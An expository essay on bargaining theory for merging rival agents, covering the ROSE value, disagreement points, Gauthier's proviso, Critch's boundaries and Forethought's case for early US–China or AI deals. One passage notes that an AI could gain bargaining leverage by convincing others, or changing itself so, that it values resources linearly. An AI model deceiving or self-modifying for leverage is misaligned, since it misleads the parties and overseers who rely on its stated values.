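The ROSE value limits how much B can gain from crueler threats. The most B can demand is all 100 units, and a threatened loss of 48 is enough to extract them. A worse threat gains B nothing more, whereas under the CoCo value each extra unit of harm gains B another half unit. The parties therefore have less reason to compete to devise the worst outcome, but B still gains 24 units by having a sufficiently bad one ready.

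The case with Alice and Bob relies on the same distinction. Bob's threat earned him nothing because his options were single actions. If he could also commit to hurting Alice unless she paid, that policy would be one of his options, and the formula would give him more for it. The ROSE value therefore doesn't answer the objection about agents that choose their whole policy in advance.

Later work has gone only a little further. In a comment on the ROSE value, Diffractor described a candidate that seemed to solve the problem of conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Diffractor later edited the comment to report another candidate that "provably evades" the problem but still needs much work. As of September 2025, Diffractor's profile page listed no series developing it, so nobody else can yet check whether it works or what its trade-offs are.

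### Comparing a deal with a coin flip

When the parties can't pay each other and the frontier is curved, Diffractor uses the frontier's slope as an exchange rate between their utilities. Each side's ideal deal is the one it likes best among those the other would accept instead of walking away. At a ROSE point, both sides fall short of their ideal deals by the same amount at this exchange rate. A game can have several ROSE points. Diffractor's general proof that such solutions exist doesn't cover the ROSE version, so some games might have none.

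The disagreement point affects this calculation only by limiting what each side can demand. Suppose A's favorite deal would leave B with 20, and B would get 15 if the talks failed. If failure instead meant that sharks would eat B, as in Diffractor's example, the ROSE points would not move, because A could already demand its favorite deal.

When rivals want the same resources, the ROSE value usually leaves the incentive to build weapons that win wars as strong as it is under Nash's solution. In the 100-unit example, each side would like everything, so the other's fighting payoff always limits its demands. The division is again 58–42, and it still moves to 66–34 if A buys weapons that raise its chance of winning to 70%. The result is similar on Tomasik's curved frontier, where an 80% chance of victory gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 34, almost the same as Nash's solution.

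Diffractor also proposes that any deal should give both sides at least as much as they would expect from a coin flip over who chooses the outcome. The winner gets its favorite outcome among those the loser would accept over walking away. The expected result is called the random-dictator point, and both sides do at least this well at every ROSE point. The coin flip also gives neither side a reason to lie about which outcome it prefers.

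Nash's solution can give a party less than it would expect from a coin flip between the two parties' favorite deals. Suppose A's favorite deal gives A 10 and B 8, B's favorite gives A 0 and B 10, and they can draw lots between the two. If both get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution picks A's favorite, so B gets 8 instead of the 9 it would expect from a coin flip. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) proposes a different minimum that any reasonable solution should meet, and gives an example in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets it but Nash's does not. A party that gets less than this minimum would have a reason to take the dispute to an outside court.

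The coin flip can also serve as the disagreement point. In Soileau's *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008), if the parties fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, picks the outcome. Among outcomes it likes equally, that party must choose the one the other prefers, so it can't hurt the other for nothing. On Tomasik's frontier, the flip gives each side an expected 50. Each would reject any deal that gives it less, which narrows the range of possible deals. A second flip over the remaining deals would give the ecologists 62.5 and the welfarists about 60. Soileau proves that repeating this process always narrows the range to a single deal, which here gives the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61.

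Diffractor suggests a similar procedure for choosing among several ROSE points. The parties bargain over which to use, and each round improves what they will get if the next one fails. They could stop after ten rounds with little left to argue about. Diffractor hasn't proved that the procedure works, and one reader worried that a stubborn party might threaten to destroy everything to win the little that remained in dispute.

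Soileau's coin is fair however well armed the parties are. If A and B agreed to flip it for all 100 units and gave up the right to fight over the result, each would expect 50 and neither would gain from weapons. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war, it would expect 48 from fighting and would do slightly better by flipping. At 70%, it would expect 56 from fighting and would refuse to flip.

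## The case for measuring gains from a world without interaction or coercion

The ROSE value removes much of the reward for spite, but a party still gains as much as before from an army that can win a war. Some philosophers would also have the disagreement point exclude everything a party could gain by force, including the proceeds of wars it would gladly start. Their debate is about the social contract, an imagined agreement by which people leave a lawless condition and accept common rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the "initial situation" in such theories is what bargaining theory calls the no-agreement position.

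### Bargaining from the balance of attack and defense

The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), started from what people would hold if there were no law. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he imagined two people living on separate islands, each on what they produce, who then end up on the same island. Each can now steal the other's stores and has to spend effort guarding their own. Eventually neither can do better by changing only their own mix of producing, guarding and stealing. Buchanan, following the economist Winston Bush, called this the natural distribution. He argued that people can't negotiate until they reach it, and that their first contract will be to disarm, since both would rather spend the effort on producing goods.

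Buchanan gives no special standing to a starting point in which everyone keeps what they produce, though he accepts that people might settle on this rule because it is simple. Someone who produces little and steals well may be better off without law, and would never agree to the rule.

The arming model in which each side's share of the remaining goods is proportional to its guns shows how this can happen. Suppose A starts with 80 units and B with 20. B spends everything on guns and A spends about 25 units, which leaves A with 30.6 and B with 24.7. B would have only 20 if each side kept its own goods, so A must hand over at least 4.7 units before B will agree to respect property. If they disarmed and equally split the gains over the armed outcome, B would get 47.

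When people are very unequal, the contract may amount to slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong, who let them keep a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan includes this case to make the theory fully general, and says his aim is to explain how law could emerge among unequal, self-interested people.

### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, argued that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by worsening someone else's position. He called this condition the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's view that people may take unowned land by working on it if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read Locke's condition as a ban on making others worse off. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Gauthier found Nozick's version too strict because people can sometimes avoid harming others only by harming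 themselves. Gauthier therefore allows people to worsen someone's position as far as they must to avoid worsening their own, but not to better their own situation through dealings that worsen another's. "Better" and "worse" are relative to what each could expect if the other were absent.

The proviso forbids people to profit from harming each other, but it permits some other harms. Someone who seizes the crop from a field I planted violates it, because they gain food that wouldn't exist without me and I lose my work. They may take the crop if they compensate me fully. Full compensation means leaving me no worse off, which can cost them less than the market price. A family that dumps its waste in a river doesn't violate the proviso if it has no other dealings with the people downstream, because it would be just as well off if nobody lived there.

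According to Lehning (1990) in *Right constraints*, people enter the bargain under this rule with a right to their own bodies and abilities, to the products of their labor, and to goods they acquired without taking advantage of anyone, where private possession benefits everyone. Gauthier doesn't try to make people equal, so the more talented still start with more.

### Why a coerced bargain might not last

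In Gauthier's story about a society of masters and slaves, a master suggests putting away the whips if the slaves will continue to serve voluntarily. The masters would no longer have to spend resources on coercion and the slaves would no longer be beaten, so both sides seem to gain.

Suppose a master and a slave would each have 40 units if they had never met. Coercion gives the master 60 and the slave 5, and by working together freely they could produce 100. Splitting the gains equally from the coerced starting point would give the master 77.5 and the slave 22.5. But the bargain ends the coercion, which was the slave's only reason to serve, so the slave could leave and have 40. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's reply to someone who seizes his goods and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." If they measured gains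 from 40 each instead, the master and slave would both get 50, and the slave would have no reason to leave.

Buchanan expected two people to keep their contract because each knows that breaking it would bring back the old conflict. As Torek reports, Gauthier thought this threat was empty because returning to conflict would benefit nobody. Gauthier also warned that rewarding former predators encourages others to use predation and coercion before they bargain. The arming models support the same objection to power-based weights.

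Whether the threat is empty depends on what the predator would have in peace. In the earlier example, A starts with 70 units and B with 30, and the natural distribution gives each of them 25. If they disarm and split the gains equally, each gets 50, so A has to hand over 20 units. Suppose A later stops paying but doesn't rearm. B can keep its 30 units in peace or return to an arms race that would leave it with 25, so the threat is empty, as Gauthier argues. But if A starts with 80 units and B with 20, B would get 24.7 from the arms race and only 20 from peace without payment. The master is in a similar position, since slavery brings in 60 units and living apart only 40. Gauthier's argument then works only if the master would find it hard to bring back the whips.

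The argument faces a different problem if the merger is irreversible. Once A and B have become a single agent with fixed weights, neither can leave, so it no longer matters whether they would comply voluntarily. An agent that objects to coerced terms has to refuse them before the merger. Gauthier recommends a readiness to cooperate only on fair terms, which he calls narrow compliance. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in his account, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposed to solve it by amending the definition of narrow compliance.

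A stronger party could also adopt a disposition to accept only terms that reflect its strength. Gauthier's answer relies on the parties being equally rational. He granted that people cooperate without the proviso, but thought such cooperation tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology. The exception for technology matters a lot for rival AIs, since one may well have better technology than the other.

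### Starting from the other party's absence

A no-interaction baseline is a disagreement point set at what each party would have if the other did not exist or never affected it. In the 100-unit example, suppose A alone would hold 40 units and B alone would hold 50. A merger then adds 10 units to what they would have had separately, and an equal split of those gives A 45 and B 55. B gets the larger share although A would probably win a war. (A could also get 48 by fighting, so it might not accept.)

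If A buys weapons that raise its chance of winning to 70%, the split stays at 45–55 and A has wasted the money. B gains nothing from a device that could impose a loss of 30 on A. But if A builds a factory and could hold 50 units alone, its share rises to 55. A keeps all 10 of the extra units, whereas it would keep 5.8 if the parties measured the surplus from their fighting payoffs. As long as both sides keep to the rule, they gain by producing and have no reason to arm.

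The baseline and the proviso can give different results. Suppose A and B have traded for years, and A has gained 6 units and B 2. Nobody lost from the trade, so the proviso lets them start from 46 and 52, and splitting the remaining 2 units equally gives 47 and 53. The no-interaction baseline ignores the trade and still gives 45 and 55.

The no-interaction baseline and the proviso can also differ over harm that brings no profit. If A's waste ruins 10 of B's units, the no-interaction baseline still credits B with the 50 it would have had in A's absence. The proviso might let the parties start from 40 each. If the merger would end the pollution and restore the total to 100, each would then get 50. But Gauthier's river example covers only neighbors who have no other dealings, and it's unclear how much of the exemption still applies once they start to bargain.

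### Resources that neither side has reached

The 45–55 split assumes that the resources A would hold alone don't overlap with those B would hold alone. But rival AIs spreading through space might want the same stars. Suppose A alone could reach 80 of the 100 units and B alone could reach 90. The baseline payoffs then total 170, so no agreement can leave each side as well off as it would be alone. Buchanan's islanders have this problem too, because sharing one island makes food harder to get.

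The parties could share the shortfall of 70 equally, which again gives 45 and 55, or scale both claims down in proportion, which gives about 47 and 53. Nash's solution doesn't help them choose, since it needs a deal that leaves both sides better off than the disagreement point. If each could eventually have reached everything alone, either method gives an equal split.

Torek argues that the proviso protects far less than Gauthier thought. In a simplified version of Buchanan's world, a scarce good falls from the sky onto each of two people, and Gauthier would let them keep what lands on them. But if one had been absent, their share would have fallen on the ground, and the other could have picked it up. Someone who takes that share is therefore no better off than they would have been alone, so the proviso doesn't forbid taking it. Similarly, if I farm the best land and you would have farmed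 it in my absence, you may take enough of my crop to make up your loss, without paying me.

When rivals want the same resources, the proviso may permit most of the seizures it was supposed to rule out. If A could have reached 80 units in B's absence, seizing any of them doesn't count as bettering A's situation, even if B got there first. B can give the same excuse for seizing them back.

Gauthier argued for private claims by imagining a woman, Eve, who lives on an island where everyone uses all the land. If she could be sure of keeping one plot, she could farm it intensively and give up her use of the rest, and the others might be better off too. Torek replies that the proviso still wouldn't oblige the others to stay off her plot. Someone could take part of her harvest without her consent and leave her no worse off by compensating her for her labor and the use she had planned. Torek concludes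 that property rights need a richer moral foundation than the proviso.

### Creators, defenses and old seizures

If A trained B, it's hard to say what B would have in A's absence, because the answer depends on when that absence begins. If A had never existed, B wouldn't exist, so B's baseline is zero. A merger then adds 60 units to A's 40, and splitting that gain equally gives A 70 and B 30. But if A vanished today, B would still have its 50 units, and an equal split of the gain would give A 45 and B 55, which is 25 more for B than in the first case.

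Gauthier's account of natural talents doesn't settle the date. He assigns people their abilities because nobody else could use those abilities in their absence. But an AI's developer may be able to copy it and use the copy for other purposes. Lehning describes a more general doubt held by John Rawls, who thought it made no sense to estimate what people would produce outside society and adjust their shares accordingly. Two AIs that learned from the same human writing, on chips from the same factory, might not have separate histories to compare either.

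The proviso is also difficult to apply to defense. Buchanan counts defense and predation as a single kind of effort, so a talent for either improves a person's starting point. Under the proviso, A may build a wall to protect its 40 units, because it is only avoiding a loss, but it may not use the wall as cover for raids that raise its holdings to 48. The parties would therefore have to agree on what each piece of equipment is for. They might also disagree about preventive war, since a declining power could say that it attacks now only to avoid losing territory later.

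Nobody would need walls in a world without rivals, so the no-interaction baseline avoids this argument. But building walls still uses up resources. If A spends 5 of its 40 units on them, only 95 of the 100 units are left to divide. The baseline is still 40 for A and 50 for B, so dividing the remaining gain equally gives A 42.5 and B 52.5. Each gets 2.5 less than it would have without the walls, which means B absorbs half of A's spending on defense.

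The parties must also decide how to treat old seizures. Suppose A took 10 units from B long ago, and they now hold 50 and 40. Starting from present holdings would give A 55 and B 45, while undoing the seizure would give A 45 and B 55. As Lehning quotes him, Gauthier requires that people acquired their endowments without taking advantage of "any other co-operator", so he would undo it. That phrase leaves out victims who are no longer around to join the deal. If A has since turned the 10 units into 30, the parties also have to guess what B would have done with them. A rule that forgave seizures after some number of years would give A a reason to seize early and wait.

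### Whether the baseline itself needs agreement

Lehning objects that Gauthier's contract rests on rights nobody has agreed to. He suggests that the parties first make a contract defining their starting rights, then bargain over the gains from cooperation. Gauthier had argued that rights have to come first, because people can't bargain until they know what each of them brings to the bargain. Lehning's proposal runs into this difficulty, because talks about starting rights can also fail, and the parties would need to know what happens if they do.

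Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it's irrational to comply with a deal that makes one worse off, but disagrees about what the deal should be compared with. Gauthier compares it with the parties never having met, while Viminitz compares it with what would happen if they failed to agree. Viminitz adds that the choice between these baselines is often a matter of life and death. In the 100-unit example, a share of 45 gives A more than the 40 it would have had alone but less than the 48 it expects from a war. Viminitz's comparison is the better guide to whether A will sign once the parties have armed, but Gauthier's is more useful for choosing a rule beforehand, when the aim is to give A less reason to arm.

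### Boundaries instead of absence

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes choosing the disagreement point without imagining that anyone is absent. What people get if talks fail can depend on how they behaved during the talks. For instance, someone who makes a threat in a business negotiation may be arrested instead of going home. A fallback stays fixed only if each party has a protected place to withdraw to.

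Critch finds such places behind boundaries that separate a living system from its surroundings, like a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a network firewall or a national border. To find the disagreement point, he would first look for a physical boundary strong enough to let the parties disengage. If there is none, he would ask whether a social convention protects a boundary, and if not, whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew their own positions.

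If A has 40 units inside its boundary, B has 50 inside its own, and a merger adds 10, the parties again get 45 and 55. This method is easier to apply than the no-interaction baseline when one party created the other, because it starts from today's boundaries. But an AI that runs on its developer's servers is inside the developer's firewall and may have no boundary of its own. The method also protects what a party seized in the past once it is inside that party's boundary, and stars that nobody has reached have no boundaries.

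Power also still matters, because a wall counts as physically strong only if the other side can't easily break it. Better weapons could therefore change where the boundaries are. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Critch's post, described how this might happen in stages. If the parties can't agree while respecting each other's boundaries, the conflict escalates and they bargain again from tighter ones. With each failed round, the disagreement point could move closer to what they would get from war. Critch offers the boundary idea as a direction for research and doesn't give a formula.

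### An equal lottery over whose values prevail

In January 2010, a LessWrong commenter discussing how one AI could represent a group of people suggested a starting point that depends on neither history nor borders. Each person would get an AI with that person's utility function, and on a set date a supervising program would choose one of these AIs at random to take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help in enforcing their agreements. They would probably all prefer some compromise to the gamble, and once they had agreed on one, it would no longer matter which AI the program chose.

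For two rivals that value resources linearly, the lottery is worth 50 units to each, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Soileau's coin flip gives the same result. The table compares the lottery with the other starting points. In the last column, A takes 10 units from B before the talks, without changing A's chance of winning a war.

| Starting point | Split (A, B) | A's gain from weapons that raise its odds to 70% | A's gain from producing 10 more units | A's gain from seizing 10 units |
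|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting payoffs | 58, 42 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| The other party's absence | 45, 55 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Present boundaries | 45, 55 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal lottery | 50, 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, A gains nothing by seizing goods because a war would put all 100 units at stake anyway. The figures for boundaries rest on the assumption that an earlier seizure moves the boundaries but A's weapons don't.

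To counter extortion, the commenter also suggested that each AI score any outcome worse than the lottery as equal to the lottery. Threatening the AI with something terrible would then have no effect, but the AI would also give up nothing to prevent a real catastrophe.

One reader objected that powerful people would never agree to a lottery with equal chances after working hard for their power. The commenter replied that the distribution of bargaining power was mostly a separate question, and that the lottery could use other odds. But if the odds followed power, each side would again have a reason to arm.

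An equal lottery also favors whichever side enters the most agents. If A can split itself into two agents with the same aims before the draw, one of them has two chances in three of winning, and A's expected share rises from 50 units to about 67. Copying a program probably takes far fewer resources than building an army, so the parties would have to agree on who counts as a separate agent before they could agree to an equal lottery.

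## The case for merging before anyone knows who will be stronger

An equal split may be easier to agree on early, because a side that is already ahead would have to give up more to accept it. While each side has about an even chance of ending up the stronger, a rule based on what each would get by fighting gives the same division as a fair coin flip. If both also start with the same resources, a rule based on what each would get without interacting gives that division too. The two sides can then agree without settling which rule is right.

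*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this idea to the United States and China. Each could promise that if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The winner has no reason to offer this deal once the race is over, but both countries should want it beforehand, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of having everything.

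An early deal insures each side against turning out to be the weaker one. If it fixes the shares permanently, it also removes the reward for arming later. In the earlier arming model, two sides start with 50 units each and expect to bargain under the split-the-surplus rule. Each spends 22.2 units on guns and ends up with 27.8. If they signed a binding equal split before either bought guns, each would keep all 50.

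### A sure half or a chance of everything

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, by Fin Moorhouse, published by Forethought on 13 March 2026, calculates what the insurance is worth. It considers deals that people might make before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI. In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take almost everything. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each side is equally likely to win.

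The paper assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. We can represent this with logarithmic utility. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so an even gamble between the two amounts has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain (the gamble's certainty equivalent). An equal split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

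If the United States has a probability $p$ of winning, the gamble is worth $10^{4p}$ units to it and $10^{4(1-p)}$ to China. Each will accept any deal that gives it more than that. The surplus is what remains after both have received their minimum:

$$S(p)=10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}.$$

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
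| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both powers would prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Some deal is better for both than the gamble at any odds short of certainty, but when the odds are very uneven, the deal has to be very uneven too. If the American chance of winning were 99%, the United States would want at least 91% of everything.

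### What the parties lose by waiting

Forethought also shows that the expected surplus shrinks over time, whatever the odds are now. If both powers are rational and have the same information, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because both would already have adjusted their estimates. But the odds will move, and the surplus shrinks more when they become more uneven than it grows when they become more even.

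Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news next year will change this to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now. After the news it will be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. If the powers divide the surplus equally, a deal today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. A deal next year would give the United States either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. For China, waiting is worth 3,759. But China could offer the United States slightly more than 6,091 today and still keep about 3,900, so both can gain by signing now. Forethought reaches the same general conclusion, that the weaker side can compensate the stronger one for not waiting.

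Uncertainty also helps cooperation in a different model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner and a laggard decide whether to race to build superintelligence or pause. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build it makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure it could win by racing.

### Agents that value resources linearly

The insurance is worth nothing to an agent that doesn't mind risk. If both sides value resources linearly, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the 5,000 from an equal split. The gamble is worth half a unit more only because the loser of the race keeps 1 unit on top of the winner's 10,000, while the deal divides 10,000. If the totals were the same, the two options would be worth the same.

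Economists measure risk aversion with an index that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people's index is usually above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. The table applies four values of the index to Forethought's example.

| Index of risk aversion | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble at even odds | Chances of winning at which an equal split suits both |
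|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5,000.5 | None |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| 1.4 | 5.3 | 1% to 99% |

The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for governments that have ordinary human attitudes to risk than for Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs. Tomasik's agent, whose utility grows with the square of its resources, would even give up some resources to keep the gamble.

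Two agents that value resources linearly can both gain from merging only if it saves resources. Suppose they are competing for 10,000 units and a war would destroy a fifth of them. At even odds, fighting is worth only about 4,000 units to each side, compared with 5,000 from an equal split. Both would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. Savings on arms can matter even more. If each side's share of the 10,000 units were proportional to its spending on guns, the simplest arming model predicts that each would spend 2,500 units on guns and be left with 2,500.

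A shared danger can have the same effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join an AI treaty enforced by devices built into the hardware, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. For example, suppose racing for 10,000 units carried a 40% risk of a disaster that left both sides with nothing. An agent that values each unit equally and has an 80% chance of winning if no disaster occurs would expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 4,800 units, less than half of the total. If the leader were still unwilling, the other side could offer concessions.

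For linear agents, the surplus doesn't shrink as the odds become clearer. If war destroys a fifth of the total, the two sides' minimums add up to about 8,000 units at any odds, so an agreement saves about 2,000. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each side expects the same share whether it signs now or later, provided neither arms in the meantime. A later merger would avoid war just as well, so linear agents have a reason to merge early only if they would otherwise spend resources on arms while they waited.

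When one side values resources linearly and the other is risk averse, there is a lot to gain from a deal, but the linear side is better placed to claim it. At even odds, the linear side needs about 5,000 units to give up the gamble, while a side with logarithmic utility needs only 100. In the pie example, Nash's solution likewise gave two thirds to the agent that was indifferent to risk. An AI could therefore benefit from convincing others that it values resources linearly, or from changing itself so that it does.

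### When the parties disagree about who would win

Forethought's deals don't rely on disagreement about the odds. But suppose A and B each think their own technology has a 70% chance of proving stronger. If each wants a share equal to its estimate, their claims will total 140 units when there are only 100 to divide.

Critch showed that an efficient merged agent shifts weight toward the party that predicts its observations better. A and B could use this to turn their disagreement into a bet. They start with equal weights, and each gives its own technology a 70% chance of being stronger. When the merged agent later finds out whose is stronger, that side's weight becomes 0.7 and the other's 0.3. With logarithmic utility, the merged agent divides the resources in proportion to the weights, so the stronger side gets 70 units and the other gets 30. Each side thinks it will probably win, so it values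 the bet the same as a guaranteed 54 units, compared with the 50 it would get from a fixed equal split.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Both would rather give the whole cake to whoever guesses the color correctly than split it in half, since each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. No fixed weights on their utilities can produce this policy. If the weights are nearly equal, the robot always splits the cake, and if they are unequal enough, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

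For linear agents, the stakes of the bet are much higher. The merged agent gives everything to the side with more weight, so A gets all 100 units if its technology proves stronger and nothing if it doesn't. Each side expects 70 units, so both willingly agree to a winner-take-all contest that their merger could have avoided.

A bet on strength can also bring back the incentive to arm. If A and B still exist separately when the merged agent observes who is stronger, each has a reason to improve its technology first. Critch's theorem covers only what the merged agent does, and Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which its creators keep some active control. A and B could avoid the problem by betting only on things that neither can influence, but they would then give up some bets that both want to make.

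The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights either. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate what it could get without a deal in order to start with a higher weight. Critch and Russell add that such a contract helps only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled. The side that lost the bets will have the most reason to break the contract.

### Whether the stronger side would keep the deal

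A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Forethought accepts that this is a serious problem. A side confident of taking nearly everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation.

How soon a side is tempted to break the deal depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose a side that breaks the deal gets either 10,000 units or 1, while keeping the deal guarantees it 5,000. With logarithmic utility, it gains by breaking the deal only if its chance of winning is above about 92%. With linear utility, it gains once that chance passes one half. Agents with linear utility therefore gain less from an early deal and need stronger enforcement to keep it.

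Forethought suggests several ways to enforce an early deal:

- **Balanced growth.** The two sides grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. This can work if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped to meet the second condition by limiting defenses, so that both sides stayed vulnerable.
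- **Self-commitment.** Each side gives AI systems the power to punish violations, including its own.
- **A joint enforcer.** The two sides build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems that they design together.
- **Gradual merging.** They combine overlapping functions and come to depend on each other, as the early members of the European Union did with trade policy.

A side might still secretly build the technology it needs to break away. Self-commitment has a similar weakness, because the other side may not be able to check that the AI systems do what their owner claims. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work for such a high-stakes deal, but is more hopeful than not.

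A complete merger would leave no separate side to break the deal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Should we make grand deals about post AGI outcomes* proposed that the United States and China build a single AI to serve a common idea of the good, and pointed out that this would also solve the enforcement problem. Another commenter said this was a values handshake. A third thought that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this far, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to build it safely.

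Two rival AIs can merge early only if they already know how. Building a trustworthy joint agent might take the same advances that would give one of them a decisive lead. Until they can build such an agent, they can only promise to merge later, and whichever becomes stronger can break that promise.

### Arming before the deal

If the parties know when they will fix their shares, they may arm before that date instead of after it. How much they gain depends on the rule they expect to use. In Forethought's example, suppose the United States raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% just before the talks.

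| Rule for the early deal | US share at 50% | US share at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split at any odds that both would accept | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Each side's minimum plus half the surplus | 5,000 | 5,106 |
| Nash's solution | 5,000 | about 5,940 |

Under Nash's solution, the ten extra points of probability give the United States more than nine extra points of share. Risk aversion makes both sides willing to accept an equal split over a wide range of odds, but it doesn't make them choose it. To remove the reward for arming, the parties have to commit to an equal split whatever the odds.

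Signing sooner also helps, because the parties have had less time to prepare and know less about which weapons will matter. They might also base the shares on forecasts of what each could build, if they could trust those forecasts.

The prospect of talks can make arming more attractive even when nobody has chosen a rule. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, modeled two players who secretly decide whether to pay to become strong, and then each demand a share of a prize. If the demands total more than the prize, they fight. Letting the players talk first makes war less likely at any given level of arms, but it makes arming less risky, so they arm more often. Unless arms are very cheap or very expensive, the overall chance of war goes up.

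A mediator can prevent this in the model by hearing from each player privately and then proposing a settlement. The mediator sometimes keeps a strong player from learning that its opponent is weak, so the strong player accepts less favorable terms. Arming then brings a smaller benefit, so fewer players arm. The mediator needs no power to enforce the settlement. But the model assumes each side can hide its strength, so the result may not apply to AIs that can inspect each other.

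Delaying a binding agreement can do harm. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that choose their environmental policies now and negotiate limits on emissions later. A region that invests less in clean technology will pollute more if the talks fail. This makes failure worse for the other region, which then has to concede more. Both regions therefore have an incentive to invest less, so even after they reach an agreement, emissions are higher than if they had signed a binding one at the start. Emissions can even be higher than if the regions had never negotiated. Two rival AIs that agree only to discuss a merger in ten years could likewise spend those years making a breakdown worse for each other.

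### When a fixed-term deal runs out

Parties that are unsure about a permanent deal could start with a temporary one. Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But as the end of a deal approaches, both sides may race for a better position in the next negotiation, and the existing deal could collapse. If one side has become much stronger by then, the new terms will favor it.

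A fixed-term agreement postpones the incentive to arm. In the earlier example, where the two sides dispute 100 units every year, each spends up to 200 units on guns before a permanent merger. If they first agree on an equal split for ten years, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, that spending falls to about 70 units per side in today's terms. With a twenty-year agreement, it falls to about 24.

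Finke (2026) raises a similar worry in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Developers who expect such an agreement to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a sprint. Finke's review of earlier treaties shows they can end in other ways too. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, after several members had already broken it in letter or in spirit. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. It renewed the New START nuclear treaty with Russia only days before it was due to expire in 2021, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed.

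Finke recommends a five-year agreement on AI, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data center has taken so far. Two rivals dividing future resources would be safer if they renewed their deal long before it ended, while neither knew who would lead in the next period.

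### Choosing before there is time to reflect

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous and lasting decisions before they were wise enough. Buying insurance and never needing it isn't necessarily a mistake, but people might also realize later that their reasoning was bad from the start. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

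The paper suggests some safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. Society could cap the share of their future resources they may commit, perhaps at 10%. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judged that they had made a serious mistake, given what they could have known at the time.

Between two armed rivals, such safeguards would weaken the deal's effect on arming. If the rivals could divide only 10% of future resources in advance, they would still compete for the other 90%, and in the simplest arming model they would buy 90% as many guns as they would without a deal. A power to cancel the deal would also give the side that pulled ahead a respectable excuse to leave.

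Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only who owns what, and not how the owners use it. This fits a division of resources better than a merger. If A and B each receive half the resources, each can keep thinking about what it wants and change its mind. A merged agent with fixed utility functions would pursue what A and B wanted on the day they signed. They could instead build it to pursue what each would want after more reflection, but they would then have to agree on how the agent should work that out.

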